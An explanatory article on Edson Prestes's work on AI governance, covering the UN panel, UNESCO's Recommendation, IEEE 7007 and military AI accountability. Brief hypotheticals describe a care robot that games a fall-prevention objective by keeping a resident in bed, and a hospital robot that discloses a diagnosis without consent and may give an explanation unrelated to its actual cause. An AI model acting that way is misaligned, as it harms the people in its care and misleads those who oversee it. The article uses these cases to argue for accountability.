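# Edson Prestes on AI, Human Rights and Human Dignity in Digital Governance

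## Who is Edson Prestes, and where are his views recorded?

Edson Prestes is a Brazilian roboticist and full professor of informatics at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre. Over the past decade he has helped write several international texts on how governments and engineers should handle artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. They include a report to the UN Secretary-General, a recommendation that UNESCO's member states adopted, and a technical standard of the IEEE, the international association of engineers.

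Those texts belong to digital governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which societies control digital technology. The approach associated with Prestes starts from human rights and human dignity. Under this approach, people remain answerable for what machines do, and published ethical principles need to be backed by standards and law. Much of the evidence for it is in documents with many authors, so separating what Prestes thinks from what a committee agreed takes some care.

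### From mobile robots to shared definitions

Prestes completed his first degree, in computer science, at the Federal University of Pará, in the Amazon region, in 1996. He then moved to the far south of Brazil for a master's degree (1999) and a doctorate (2003) at UFRGS, where he now teaches. On his page there, he describes himself as head of the Phi Robotics Research Group and a fellow of CNPq, Brazil's national research council. Much of the work he lists is plain engineering. He and three colleagues edited a Portuguese-language book on mobile robots, *Robótica Móvel*, which won a Jabuti, Brazil's leading literary prize, in 2015. He also helped organise a competition, held from 2014 to 2017, in which teams used ground robots to detect landmines.

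Prestes came to governance through work on defining terms. He was vice-chair of the IEEE working group that wrote IEEE 1872-2015, the first standard of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The standard is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and their relations in logic so that people and machines use them in the same way. If an ontology states that every robot is a device and that every robotic system contains at least one robot, software can infer that every robotic system contains a device. Machines from different makers that share the ontology will also use "robot" in the same sense when they exchange data, which isn't guaranteed without it.

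People outside robotics also read the standard. On his page, Prestes quotes a passage about it from the White House's 2016 strategic plan for AI research, in which the White House credits such shared definitions with "unambiguous knowledge transfer among humans, robots, and other artificial systems". A few years later, Prestes chaired a group that tried to apply the same technique to a harder subject, defining ethical terms as the first standard had defined robotic ones.

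### The move into governance

In 2016 the IEEE launched *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations on the ethics of autonomous systems (robots or programs that choose actions without a person approving each one). Prestes was on the team that produced it. Work on the ethical ontology started at about the same time. By his account, the group spent four years on it before the IEEE approved the result, IEEE 7007, on 23 September 2021.

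His first appointment at the United Nations came in between, when Secretary-General António Guterres invited Prestes to join the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Guterres set up the Panel on 12 July 2018, with the philanthropist Melinda Gates and the e-commerce founder Jack Ma as its chairs. According to IISD (2019), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the Panel met in person in September 2018 and January 2019 and delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. A year later, Guterres published a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation that drew on the Panel's recommendations and on further talks with governments, companies and civil society.

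On 11 March 2020, Director-General Audrey Azoulay of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, invited Prestes to join the group of experts who would draft a global text on AI ethics. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two months after IEEE 7007 passed. In 2024 Prestes joined a UNESCO network of experts who advise governments on carrying out the Recommendation.

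That year Prestes also took on the first role in the list that deals directly with weapons and war, with the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international body that the Netherlands announced in February 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Edson Prestes e Silva Júnior* describes him as a "member" of the commission, as does the biography that ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, published for a 2026 programme. Prestes also uses "member" in the list of 24 affiliations at the top of his own page, but further down he writes that the Dutch foreign ministry invited him in 2024 to serve as a member of the commission's Expert Advisory Group. The fuller description is better because "member" alone could suggest that he sat as a commissioner.

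### Rights, dignity and kinds of rule

A human right is an entitlement that people have simply because they are human. The UN General Assembly set out the modern list in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty, and firm legal duties came later, mainly through two covenants of 1966. One covers civil and political rights such as privacy and free expression, and the other economic, social and cultural rights such as health, work and education. Each covenant binds only the states that ratify it. China has signed but not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has done the same with the other.

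A state that ratifies the covenant must keep its own agencies from violating rights and protect people against violations by others, including companies. If the police run face recognition cameras in a city centre, for example, the right to privacy applies to them directly. The government must show that a law authorises the intrusion, that the cameras serve a legitimate aim, and that the intrusion is proportionate to that aim. (A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no such balancing.) If a shopping centre runs the same cameras, the covenant places no duty on the shopping centre, but the state must regulate how the centre uses them.

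This matters for AI because private companies build most of it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main attempt to fill the gap. They restate states' duty to protect people, add a responsibility for companies to respect human rights wherever they operate, and call for remedies when people are harmed. In practice, a company should look for ways its products might harm people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. But the Guiding Principles are not a treaty either, so ignoring them does not break international law. Some countries have made parts of this process compulsory, as France did for its largest companies in 2017. How far AI companies are legally bound to respect human rights therefore depends on the country.

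Human dignity is the equal worth of every person. In the treaties, it is the reason people have rights. The Declaration's first article begins by saying that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and both covenants derive their rights from the dignity of the person. None of these texts defines the word, so opposing sides of a dispute can both appeal to it. In the dispute over assisted dying, one side invokes dignity to defend the patient's choice, and the other to defend the worth of the patient's life. Someone who wants to settle a question about AI by appealing to dignity usually also has to name a more specific right and whoever owes the duty.

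Duties can also be weaker or stronger. The manufacturer of a hospital care robot may publish a voluntary principle, such as a promise that its robots will be "transparent". This is an ethical commitment that nobody can enforce in law. Engineers may agree on a technical standard for the log in which the robot records each action and the reason for it. Following the standard is optional until the hospital writes it into the purchase contract or a law refers to it. Finally, parliament may pass a binding rule that requires such logs and lets a regulator fine manufacturers that fail to keep them.

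If the robot injures a patient, accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain what the system did and bear the consequences. A promise of transparency gives the patient's family little they can use, while a log in a standard format gives them evidence and a binding rule gives them someone to take to court. The forms also depend on each other, since a law requiring "adequate records" needs a technical description of what an adequate record is.

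None of the texts that Prestes helped to write through the Panel, UNESCO, the IEEE or the military commission is itself binding. The Panel and the commission offered advice, and IEEE 7007 is a voluntary standard. The UNESCO Recommendation has more political weight, because governments adopted it and UNESCO's constitution obliges them to report what they have done about it. However, a state that does nothing faces no legal penalty.

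### Collective texts

The texts Prestes wrote with others are weak evidence of his exact opinions. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee published the Portuguese edition of the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's report as *A era da interdependência digital* (2020). The edition's copyright notice assigns responsibility for the contents to the United Nations and the Panel, without singling out any member. The opening chapter, available in English as EuroDIG's *Introduction*, uses "we" and "us" throughout, with "we" meaning the Panel.

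The UNESCO Recommendation is a less direct record of Prestes's views. He and the other experts produced a draft, which UNESCO took through national, sub-regional and regional consultations before governments negotiated and adopted the text. A sentence in the final version may come from the experts, a consultation or a diplomat. Prestes chaired the IEEE 7007 group, but a chair cannot simply write in a preference, because an IEEE standard needs at least 75% approval in a ballot.

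Prestes comments on the texts in the first person on his UFRGS page. He is "deeply proud" of the UNESCO Recommendation and sees in it a chance to "break the power asymmetry in the domain". He is also proud of the effect of the Panel's recommendations. It is fair to conclude that he endorses both documents in general, but he does not say which paragraphs he drafted or argued against.

### His own statements

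The best evidence of Prestes's views is his own writing, but there is not much of it. Besides the UFRGS page, the main item is his reply to a survey of experts on AI and the future of humanity. The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, ran the survey with Elon University. It asked about changes up to 2030 and collected answers between 4 July and 6 August 2018, according to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018). The reply is short but useful because the Panel did not meet in person until September, so the views he gave Pew did not come from its meetings. He had, however, already spent some time on the IEEE's ethics projects.

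Prestes's interviews from 2018 and 2019 are mostly in Portuguese, and his lab's website is the best guide to them. ONU Brasil, the UN's news service in Brazil, interviewed him about the country's technological progress. Mantelli (2018), in *In an interview to ONUBR, Prof. Edson Prestes gives his opinion*, reproduces the headline, in which an expert warns that Brazil "will be run over" by the digital revolution and automation. An interview with the technology site Canaltech, from the same period or earlier, has a calmer title, "We don't need to be afraid of machines", which appears beside Mantelli (2018), in *Prof. Edson Prestes participates in the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel*. The two titles are reasonably consistent, since one is about machines and the other is about a country's readiness for them. But editors usually write headlines, and someone who read only one of these would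 get a lopsided idea of him.

A second ONU Brasil interview covered the manipulation of users online. Its date is uncertain. Pittol (2019) posted seven items about Prestes on the lab's website on 16 October 2019, including the Pew survey, which had closed more than a year before, so the interview may also be older than its posting date. The other items include an audio interview on CBN, a Brazilian radio network, and an appearance on a UN News programme in which Prestes explained the Panel's report.

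Almost all of the record for 2022 is spoken. On 25 May the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, held an online discussion with Prestes. The announcement by WFM/IGP (2022) gives the time, his IEEE title and an invitation to ask questions, but does not describe his argument. In September he was the guest on "In AI We Trust?", a podcast of the American non-profit EqualAI. EqualAI's *Dr. Edson Prestes* (2022) contains 46 minutes of audio and a short written description, in which the hosts mention his "focus on establishing human rights for a digital world" and a discussion about empathy in technology. That supports the view that rights are central for him, but the phrase is the hosts' and should not be quoted as his. IEEE TechEthics' *Edson Prestes* similarly combines a biography with a brief video interview.

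Prestes's most recent statements come from a December 2025 symposium on AI ethics and safety in Vietnam, part of the annual science week of the VinFuture Prize. Việt Nam News' *International forum discusses AI ethics and safety for humanity* (2025) places the event in Hanoi on 2 December and reports several speakers at length, but Prestes is not among them. VietNamNet's *AI pioneers call for global cooperation on ethics and safety at VinFuture* does cover him. It contains one direct quotation, about countries that use technology without developing it, and a paraphrased warning about how quickly AI systems cross borders. The article does not clearly separate these from the reporter's own commentary. For instance, two recommendations for Vietnam follow the quotation but are not attributed to Prestes, so only the quotation is safe to use as his wording.

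He later recorded the first episode of the fourth season of VinFuture's podcast. VinFuture's *Designing AI for Humanity* describes a conversation about the ethical risks of current AI and the duty to reward science that serves people. It mentions the December symposium as a past event, so the episode came out after it, most likely in 2026. Like the EqualAI episode, it is a recording with a summary in someone else's words. Prestes's entry in ELLIIT's 2026 programme at Halmstad University in Sweden is a biography.

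## Why does he want AI governance to rest on human rights and dignity?

Prestes gave his fullest answer in 2020, in his signed introduction to the Portuguese edition of the report by the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. According to a footnote, the introduction gives his own view and is not part of the original report, so it is better evidence of his reasoning than anything the Panel wrote together.

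He writes that his training in computer science almost never led him to think about how technology affects society. When he came across the debate on AI ethics in 2016, he concluded that the training had been incomplete. He began to check AI systems against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found many that violated it. Some violate the right to a private life, and others give men and women unequal opportunities. He also links environmental damage to the right to a decent life, and discrimination against minorities to the right to a fair trial.

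A few of these pairings are loose. The Declaration forbids discrimination whether or not a court is involved, and it has no article on the environment. Still, Prestes's method is to take a harm that technology causes and ask which existing right it violates.

He writes that his strongest motive is personal. He grew up in a poor family on the outskirts of Belém, where he saw people suffer in the queues of the public health service and "supposedly ethical" doctors treat patients "as objects". He asks what AI will do to communities like that one if nothing protects them from its misuse, and what their residents will live on once machines do their jobs. He also asks how people can keep control of their choices when technology can manipulate them. The ONU Brasil headlines that Mantelli and Pittol posted reflect the same worries about automation and the manipulation of users.

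### The case for a shared baseline

The first argument for basing AI governance on human rights is that states have already agreed to them. Governments negotiated the Declaration, the two covenants and later treaties on women and children long before they had to regulate AI. In a leaflet on its Recommendation, UNESCO describes the rights involved as already "anchored in binding international laws". On this view, a government that applies human rights to AI is mostly meeting its existing commitments.

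Those promises also hold on the internet. *Human Rights and Human Agency*, a chapter of the 2019 report by the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, states that human rights "apply equally online as offline". Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, drew a similar conclusion from the speed of technological change, telling a high-level event that "we need more human rights, not less" (UN News, *Human rights must anchor the digital age, says UN's Türk*, 2025).

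But even when a right clearly applies, the Panel admits that it is often "far from obvious" how to apply treaties that predate the internet. In one of its examples, a government cuts off social media after a terrorist attack to stop dangerous rumours, which also cuts people off from information they need. The Panel counted 188 internet shutdowns in 2018, up from 108 the year before. In such cases, somebody has to weigh public safety against free expression. The Panel points to India's Supreme Court, which did this kind of work when it defined what the right to privacy means in a digital setting.

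The main advantage of human rights law over a list of ethical values is that it already has a method for that weighing, the test of legality and proportionality. A company that promises both "fairness" and "innovation" can decide for itself which comes first. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) requires any limit on a right to pass that test. Prestes does not make this comparison in his introduction, so it is best treated as an argument for the approach he supports rather than one of his own.

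The Panel itself did not follow this approach very strictly. Its opening chapter, hosted by EuroDIG, lists nine values for digital cooperation, and human rights and human dignity appear together under just one of them, "respect". Members shared a belief in rights, but Prestes recalls that they often failed to reach consensus because their cultures and worldviews differed so much. He gives the example of digital IDs, which Scandinavian countries run for the benefit of the user but other countries have reportedly used to persecute minorities and political opponents. Such persecution violates human rights in any culture, but human rights do not determine whether a government should introduce digital IDs at all.

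### The declaration he wanted

At the Panel's first in-person meeting, in New York in September 2018, Prestes gave the presentation on human rights and "human agency", meaning people's ability to make their own choices. He showed cases where misuse of AI had violated rights, and described initiatives that favoured revising the Universal Declaration for the digital environment.

He then went further and argued, "numerous times" by his own account, that the Panel should propose a new Universal Declaration for the digital world. He did not persuade the Panel, and he writes that he came to accept that the idea was unworkable because starting the process could open a "Pandora's box". He does not explain the phrase, but the fear was presumably that governments hostile to parts of the 1948 Declaration would use the process to weaken it.

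The members compromised on recommendation 3A, which Prestes calls something "softer" and which covers only existing human rights agreements and standards. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Executive Summary* urges the Secretary-General to have all UN agencies review how "existing international human rights accords and standards" apply to new technologies, and to invite governments, companies, civil society and the public to give their views.

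3A was therefore not Prestes's first choice. He wanted a new text and gave it up because he became convinced that it was not feasible, not because he thought the old one was good enough. His wish for a new text may also explain why the hosts at EqualAI wrote of "establishing" digital rights in their description of his 2022 podcast interview. The episode's title is a question about whether people can "ingrain empathy" into AI, and the written description does not include his answer. The closest passage in the 2020 introduction is a question about how to reduce hate speech and make personal relations more humane.

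### From recommendation 3A to the Global Digital Compact

Recommendation 3A was only advice, from 20 members who served "in their personal capacities", according to the Secretary-General's Roadmap. Guterres still took it up. The United Nations contacted its member states and more than 300 other bodies about the report, and over 100 replied. Groups of experts then discussed the recommendations.

The United Nations' *Digital Human Rights* summarizes the Roadmap as including more guidance on how human rights standards apply in the digital age, which is close to Recommendation 3A. The summary also includes a call to put human rights "at the centre" of laws on digital technology, which goes further than the review in 3A.

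In his introduction, Prestes describes a plan for governments to negotiate the Roadmap in June 2020 and turn its recommendations into a global agreement for the UN's 75th anniversary that year. UN member states did not adopt the agreement, the Global Digital Compact, until September 2024. In it, they commit to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies and call on companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

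The Panel was only one influence on that outcome. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, asked negotiators to build on other UN work, including a report in which the High Commissioner for Human Rights called for a moratorium on some AI tools and a ban on those that cannot comply with human rights.

### Dignity in the UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states commissioned an international text on AI ethics in November 2019, four months before Prestes joined the drafting group. The expert group's revised draft, UNESCO (2020), already includes the aim of research that would "anchor AI technologies in human rights". In the final version, the same sentence reads "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and it warns against hampering "innovation and development" where the experts had written only "innovation". The experts had therefore included the human rights wording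 before governments negotiated the text, and governments kept it. This doesn't show that Prestes wrote the phrase, but it makes the Recommendation somewhat better evidence of what his group wanted than the final text alone would be.

UNESCO defines dignity in terms of "the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual human being", regardless of race, gender, age, disability or economic condition. Its text bases rights on dignity, as the treaties do, and lists respect for both as the first of four values. The others are a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

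All four values are desirable, and their order is not a formal ranking. They can conflict, and people have to weigh them in context, but the result must comply with human rights. Rights therefore limit how far anyone may go in pursuing the other values. Suppose a city wants to cut emissions with an AI system that tracks every car journey. The environmental aim counts in the system's favour, but the city must still show that it needs to track individual drivers when counting the cars on each road might be enough.

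On his UFRGS page, Prestes writes that the Recommendation puts human rights "at the forefront" of its actions, which is a fair description. His hope, also expressed there, of breaking the field's "power asymmetry" is harder to assess because he does not say who holds the power. The Recommendation does address the gap between countries. It states that poorer countries have had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics, and that the most technologically advanced countries have a "responsibility of solidarity" towards the least advanced. Those passages could help a poorer country in a negotiation, but they do not give it computing power.

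### A care robot for an older person

The Panel says that care robots raise questions about older people's rights to "dignity, privacy and agency". Prestes was guest editor of a 2020 journal issue on the subject, "Elderly Care Robotics – Technology and Ethics". The UNESCO Recommendation says that people who receive care from AI systems "should never be objectified". UNESCO does not define the term, but to objectify a person ordinarily means to treat them as a thing that has no say, much as Prestes saw doctors do in Belém.

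Suppose a care home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed, brings their medicine and watches for falls. The quickest way to lift a resident is to start as soon as the robot's arms are in position. To avoid treating her like an object, the engineers would program the robot to tell her what it is about to do, wait for her to agree, and stop if she objects.

They would also need to consider the robot's objective. If the manufacturer rewards it only for preventing falls, it may score highest by keeping her in bed. Under the Recommendation, each person decides what "quality of life" means, as long as nobody's rights are violated. She may accept some risk of falling so that she can walk to the garden, and the robot's settings should reflect her choice.

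Under other provisions, the home should assess the effects on privacy before it installs cameras or microphones. Using AI should be optional, so a resident who dislikes the robot needs a human carer. If the robot's software changes a resident's care in a way that affects her rights, she should be able to learn why and ask a named member of staff to correct it.

Most of this comes from the specific rules on privacy, choice and explanation, and little from the ban on objectifying people. Even if a robot passed every check, she could still be left alone all day because the home had used it to cut staff. That arguably harms her dignity too, but the fault lies in the staffing, which no engineer can fix.

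### Companies, disputed dignity and catastrophe

Critics can object that treaties between states are a poor foundation for governing companies. The Panel concedes much of this and notes that private decisions increasingly affect millions of people across borders. UNESCO addresses the problem by working through governments, which should make sure that companies follow its Recommendation and check their systems for harm to human rights.

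Some supporters of a rights approach now ask for more. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, Derechos Digitales (2026) called for "mandatory obligations" on companies to disclose their water and energy use and the effects of their supply chains. It proposed building on the Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty on access to information, participation and justice in environmental matters. GICJ, a human rights organisation in Geneva, reports that the UN's expert on free expression has also called for states and technology companies to be held accountable. These are still requests, but a list of ethical values binds companies even less than human rights do. The objection is therefore a better argument for new laws than for a different foundation.

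Dignity is a weaker point, because both sides of a dispute can correctly appeal to it. The resident's son might want a camera in her bathroom because lying on the floor for hours after a fall is undignified, while she refuses because being watched in the shower is undignified. UNESCO responds by tying dignity to established rights, including privacy, and asking whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate. Those rights settle far more of the dispute than dignity does. If a pressure sensor in the floor would detect the fall, the camera isn't necessary. If nothing else works, the question is harder, and her own idea of a good life should count heavily.

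The most serious objection concerns collective and catastrophic harm. A recommendation algorithm may slightly reduce trust in elections across a whole country without violating any one voter's rights in a way a court could recognise. If an AI system helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, a lawsuit afterwards would do little to remedy the harm.

The Recommendation covers harm to communities and society as well as to individuals, and it includes the interests of future generations. It leaves the final decision to a human when the effects may be irreversible. Human rights law can also apply to future harm. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, interpreted the right to life as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life.

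None of this establishes how likely a catastrophe must be before a government should stop a project, or which tests a developer should run first. Some current work on rights focuses instead on present harms. The programme for a 2026 ITU session, *How can we articulate Global AI Governance with Human Rights*, pairs "AI Safety" with reducing "harms already caused by AI systems". That emphasis fits Prestes's concern for places like the Belém of his childhood. He comes closest to discussing catastrophe in the 2020 introduction, where he asks whether artificial systems will one day decide if people live or die.

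## Who should answer for what an autonomous system does?

The collective texts that Prestes helped to write always hold a person or an organisation responsible for what an autonomous system does. In recommendation 3C of its 2019 report, the UN Panel says that engineers should design autonomous systems in ways that "enable their decisions to be explained and humans to be accountable for their use", and that audits and certification schemes should check the systems against engineering and ethical standards. The Panel also says that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines."

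Two years later, UNESCO's member states agreed on similar rules in more legal language. Under the Recommendation, it should always be possible to attribute responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". People may hand over control in limited contexts, but an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The member states also agreed, in a passage on regulation, that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves".

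UNESCO's rule against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI systems is slightly less strict than the Panel's because it begins with "As a rule", which allows exceptions. Some exceptions are sensible. An implanted defibrillator, for example, has to decide within seconds whether to shock a patient's heart, and waiting for a doctor's approval could kill the patient. The cardiologist decides beforehand to trust the device, which fits UNESCO's wording better than the Panel's.

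Neither text specifies which person should be held responsible. The Recommendation assigns responsibility to "AI actors" according to their role, and UNESCO (2021) defines an AI actor as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from researchers and programmers to companies and end users. Hundreds of people could fit that definition for a single hospital robot.

Prestes wrote both passages with others, but he also raises the life-and-death question in his own 2020 introduction. The most detailed text he worked on in this area is IEEE 7007, which was also written by a group, with Prestes as chair.

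### How IEEE 7007 works

IEEE 7007 is a vocabulary for describing what an autonomous system did, which norms applied and who was responsible. A team that included Prestes introduced it in a magazine article, *The first global ontological standard for ethically driven robotics and automation systems* (2021). They considered an ethical framework urgent because health care, education, finance and insurance were adopting autonomous systems. IEEE (2021) suggests that engineers use the standard as a guideline during development, or that people from different fields use it as a common reference for terms.

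A fuller explanation comes from Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. The 11 authors include Prestes and two legal specialists. They describe an ontology as a set of classes, the relations between them, their properties, and axioms, which are logical statements that restrict how anyone can interpret the rest. "Personal data" is a class, for instance, and "about" is a relation. In simplified notation, an axiom that connects them looks like this:

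PersonalData(d) → InformationArtifact(d) ∧ ∃p (Person(p) ∧ About(d, p))

If d is personal data, then d is an information artifact, such as a file, and d is about some person p. A program can therefore infer that a file marked as personal data concerns somebody, even if the file contains no name. The working group wrote the real axioms in the Common Logic Interchange Format, a notation for formal logic that software can process.

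The standard has a small top-level ontology of general concepts, such as plan, process and situation. Four domain ontologies build on it, covering the norms an agent should follow, the handling of personal data, the explanations a system should give people, and what happens after a violation. Developers then add concepts for their own products.

Houghtaling and colleagues do this for a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. One of its norms forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and they write it as a conditional rule. If an area is unsafe, an evacuation is headed there, and the prohibition covers that evacuation, the prohibition becomes active and the software disables the evacuation.

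The flood robot's developers have to supply that norm themselves. IEEE 7007 defines what a norm is and how it relates to a plan, but it does not list what robots must not do or prescribe an ethical theory. Two hospitals with opposite policies could both use its terms to describe their policies correctly.

### A robot reveals a diagnosis

This invented example, which is not from the standard, illustrates how the four domains fit together. A delivery robot on a hospital ward meets a visitor, who asks how his neighbour is doing. The robot has access to her medical record and tells him she has breast cancer.

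The first domain, norms and ethical principles, covers how an agent chooses what to do. The agent perceives a situation, selects a plan and carries it out, while norms limit which plans it may select. Even an industrial robot that stops whenever it detects movement nearby fits this description, according to Houghtaling and colleagues. On the ward, the hospital wants its robots to help visitors but forbids anyone to reveal health information without the patient's consent. The robot could have obeyed both norms by sending the neighbour to the nurses' desk. If no action could have satisfied both, the case would count as an "ethical dilemma" under the standard, but the hospital would still have to decide which norm came first.

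The terms for describing the violation itself come from data privacy and protection. The diagnosis is personal data, specifically health data, and the hospital is the "controller", the organisation that administers access to it. Consent in IEEE 7007 is a three-part relation. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a man who consents to share his medical record with a hospital as part of its admission process. The patient on the ward gave the same kind of consent, but it doesn't cover telling her neighbour. The disclosure therefore violates the hospital's prohibition, even though the robot had permission to read the record.

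Once the patient complains, the hospital needs to know why the robot revealed the diagnosis. In the standard's transparency and accountability domain, an explanation is a reply to someone's request and draws on several kinds of data. Some concern the robot, such as the plan it chose, the words it spoke and the result of any consent check, while others concern its surroundings, such as whether reception had registered the neighbour as a relative. The hospital also needs provenance data, which show where each item came from, including who last changed the patient's consent entry and when. The standard's categories won't help much if the hospital hasn't kept these records with their times. It must also choose the right audience for the explanation, because repeating the whole conversation to the wrong person would reveal the diagnosis again.

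The last domain, ethical violation management, is about who must answer for a violation. A monitor, either a person or software, detects the violation. In this case, a nurse overhears the conversation and reports it. Someone with authority, such as the hospital's management or a regulator, then assigns responsibility and has to justify the decision. The grounds can include the facts, the cause of the violation, and each party's duties and knowledge.

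Depending on what the records show, different people could be responsible. If the manufacturer promised a consent check that its software never performed, the manufacturer must answer for the defect. If the hospital's technicians set the robot to treat everyone on the ward as staff, the hospital is at fault. If a nurse entered consent for the wrong patient, the hospital should ask whether the form made that mistake easy.

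Responsibility can also be shared. Houghtaling and colleagues give the example of a care robot that fails to deliver medicine on time, and assign responsibility both to its designers and to those who delivered and configured it. The patient shouldn't have to work out who is responsible before she complains. She gave her data to the hospital, so it makes sense for the hospital to answer to her first and then recover any costs from the manufacturer.

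### Why the robot can't be the one to answer

Under the axioms of IEEE 7007, an autonomous system acting alone cannot be responsible for violating a norm. Houghtaling and colleagues give a legal reason and a moral one. A company can be a legal person because humans work inside it and represent it, but no humans play that role for a machine operating on its own. They also argue that a machine can't tell right from wrong and that no punishment would affect it.

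In 2017, however, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for any damage they caused. Victims could then be compensated even if nobody could identify a human at fault. But the money would still have to come from a manufacturer, an owner or an insurer, and a government can require insurance without making the robot a person. A robot with legal personality and no assets could also shield its manufacturer from claims. UNESCO's rule against legal personality therefore seems right for the machines hospitals buy today.

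A better objection is that learning systems sometimes do things that nobody intended or could reasonably have predicted. Philosophers call the resulting problem a responsibility gap. Houghtaling and colleagues reply that humans design, develop and deploy every such system, so the harm can always be attributed to people or companies. They are right about who caused the harm, but this does not show that any of them deserves blame. The law can partly avoid the problem through strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product causes even if it was not careless. This would compensate the patient but would not settle whether anyone is to blame.

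IEEE 7007 also gives machines a slightly larger role in responsibility than the UNESCO Recommendation does. It allows different levels of responsibility for autonomous systems depending on how mature a government's oversight of technology is, and a system can be part of a chain of shared responsibility for certain ethical violations. Humans must also be in that chain, so the two texts are compatible as long as "ultimate" responsibility stays with humans.

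### Responsibility in war

This position is harder to maintain for military decisions because they are often fast and involve many people. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), acknowledges that AI can unsettle familiar ideas of responsibility and make it unclear how existing rules apply. It proposes "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development and maintain it throughout the system's life. The report also calls for informed human decisions about how to develop and use these systems.

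In a foreword, two Dutch ministers warn that a system's training data may not match the situation on the ground. For example, an army might train a targeting system on desert footage and then use it in a city, where it mistakes a delivery van for a military vehicle. The official who cleared the system for use in cities may be more responsible than the commander who approved the strike. An army that applied responsibility by design would record the limits of its testing, and who was allowed to waive them, before anyone used the system.

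The commission wants firmer limits for nuclear weapons. Its chair writes that the report proposes "redlines" on AI involvement in nuclear decisions. *Responsible by Design*, the UN disarmament office's account of a discussion, records that commissioner Michael Horowitz stressed the need for a binding agreement on human control of these weapons. Governments state the general principle more bluntly in the Blueprint for Action, a separate text from the same series of summits. According to REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, humans remain responsible and accountable for military uses of AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.

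Prestes was one of 31 people in the commission's Expert Advisory Group. The report attributes its conclusions only to the chair and the 17 commissioners, and Prestes is not among the three experts it thanks by name for sustained work on the text. Writing in his own name, he calls it "our remarkable and impactful report", so he clearly supports it in general.

*Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* (Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez, 2025), a policy note with only three authors, is better evidence of what Prestes thinks than the main report. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which ran the commission's secretariat, summarises the note in its *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series* as a case for clear definitions and structured taxonomies of what AI can and cannot do. According to HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications*, experts had full discretion over their topics, and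 the notes do not represent the commission's views.

The note continues the approach of IEEE 7007. Vague terms are dangerous in a military alliance because countries can use the same words for different things. One country may use "human control" to mean that an officer approves every target, while another means that an officer can switch the system off. Both could sincerely promise human control, and nobody would discover the difference until a joint operation went wrong. The UN's disarmament office appears to see a similar need for clear terms, as it opened its 2026 webinar series on military AI with a session on vocabulary. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises that session.

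### What a vocabulary cannot do

IEEE 7007 describes agents that select plans under norms, which suits a robot that engineers have programmed with explicit rules. It fits less well when a robot's behaviour comes from a neural network trained on examples. If the hospital robot produces its answers with a language model, the software may contain no "answer visitor" plan for an investigator to inspect. The robot could generate a plausible explanation for revealing the diagnosis, but that explanation might have little to do with the actual cause.

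Engineers can put explicit checks around the learned part. Before the robot speaks, a separate program could test whether the sentence contains health data and whether the patient has agreed to share it with this listener. The check would easily catch the word "cancer", but it might miss "she starts chemotherapy on Monday" unless it also used a learned model to recognise what the sentence implies, and that model could make mistakes too.

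The vocabulary of IEEE 7007 is more useful for investigating learned behaviour than for preventing it. An investigator can establish that the robot disclosed health data without consent, and that the hospital was the controller, without knowing how the network chose its words. Houghtaling and colleagues also allow for explanations between people, such as a designer telling a regulator why a system behaved as it did.

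Robots also change after someone has checked them. Osmani (2026), in *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration*, studies this problem in the Robotic Service Ontology, a different standard for service robots. Osmani argues that even when a robot's description fully conforms to the ontology, this doesn't establish whether the robot still provides the same protected service after a repair, a new combination of parts or a move. Osmani's formal model adds conditions on the change itself, which make it possible to decide cases that logical consistency leaves open.

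A similar problem would arise with the hospital robot, although the result is not about IEEE 7007. If the hospital moved the robot from a staff-only corridor to reception, every term in its description might still be accurate, but a privacy check designed for conversations with nurses would no longer be enough. Someone would have to review the robot again after the move, and the hospital should decide in advance who will do it.

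The standard's own literature contains little evidence that engineers use IEEE 7007. Houghtaling and colleagues demonstrate it on the flood scenario and expect better validation as people build and deploy applications. They also expect many developers to prefer the Web Ontology Language, a common format that cannot express all of the standard's axioms, so translating the standard into it would lose some of the logic. The IEEE has since authorised a follow-on project, P7007.1, to define and classify the risks of AI systems, including software that controls no robot. The project shows that standards writers still find the approach useful, but a hospital relying on the standard would be stronger evidence.

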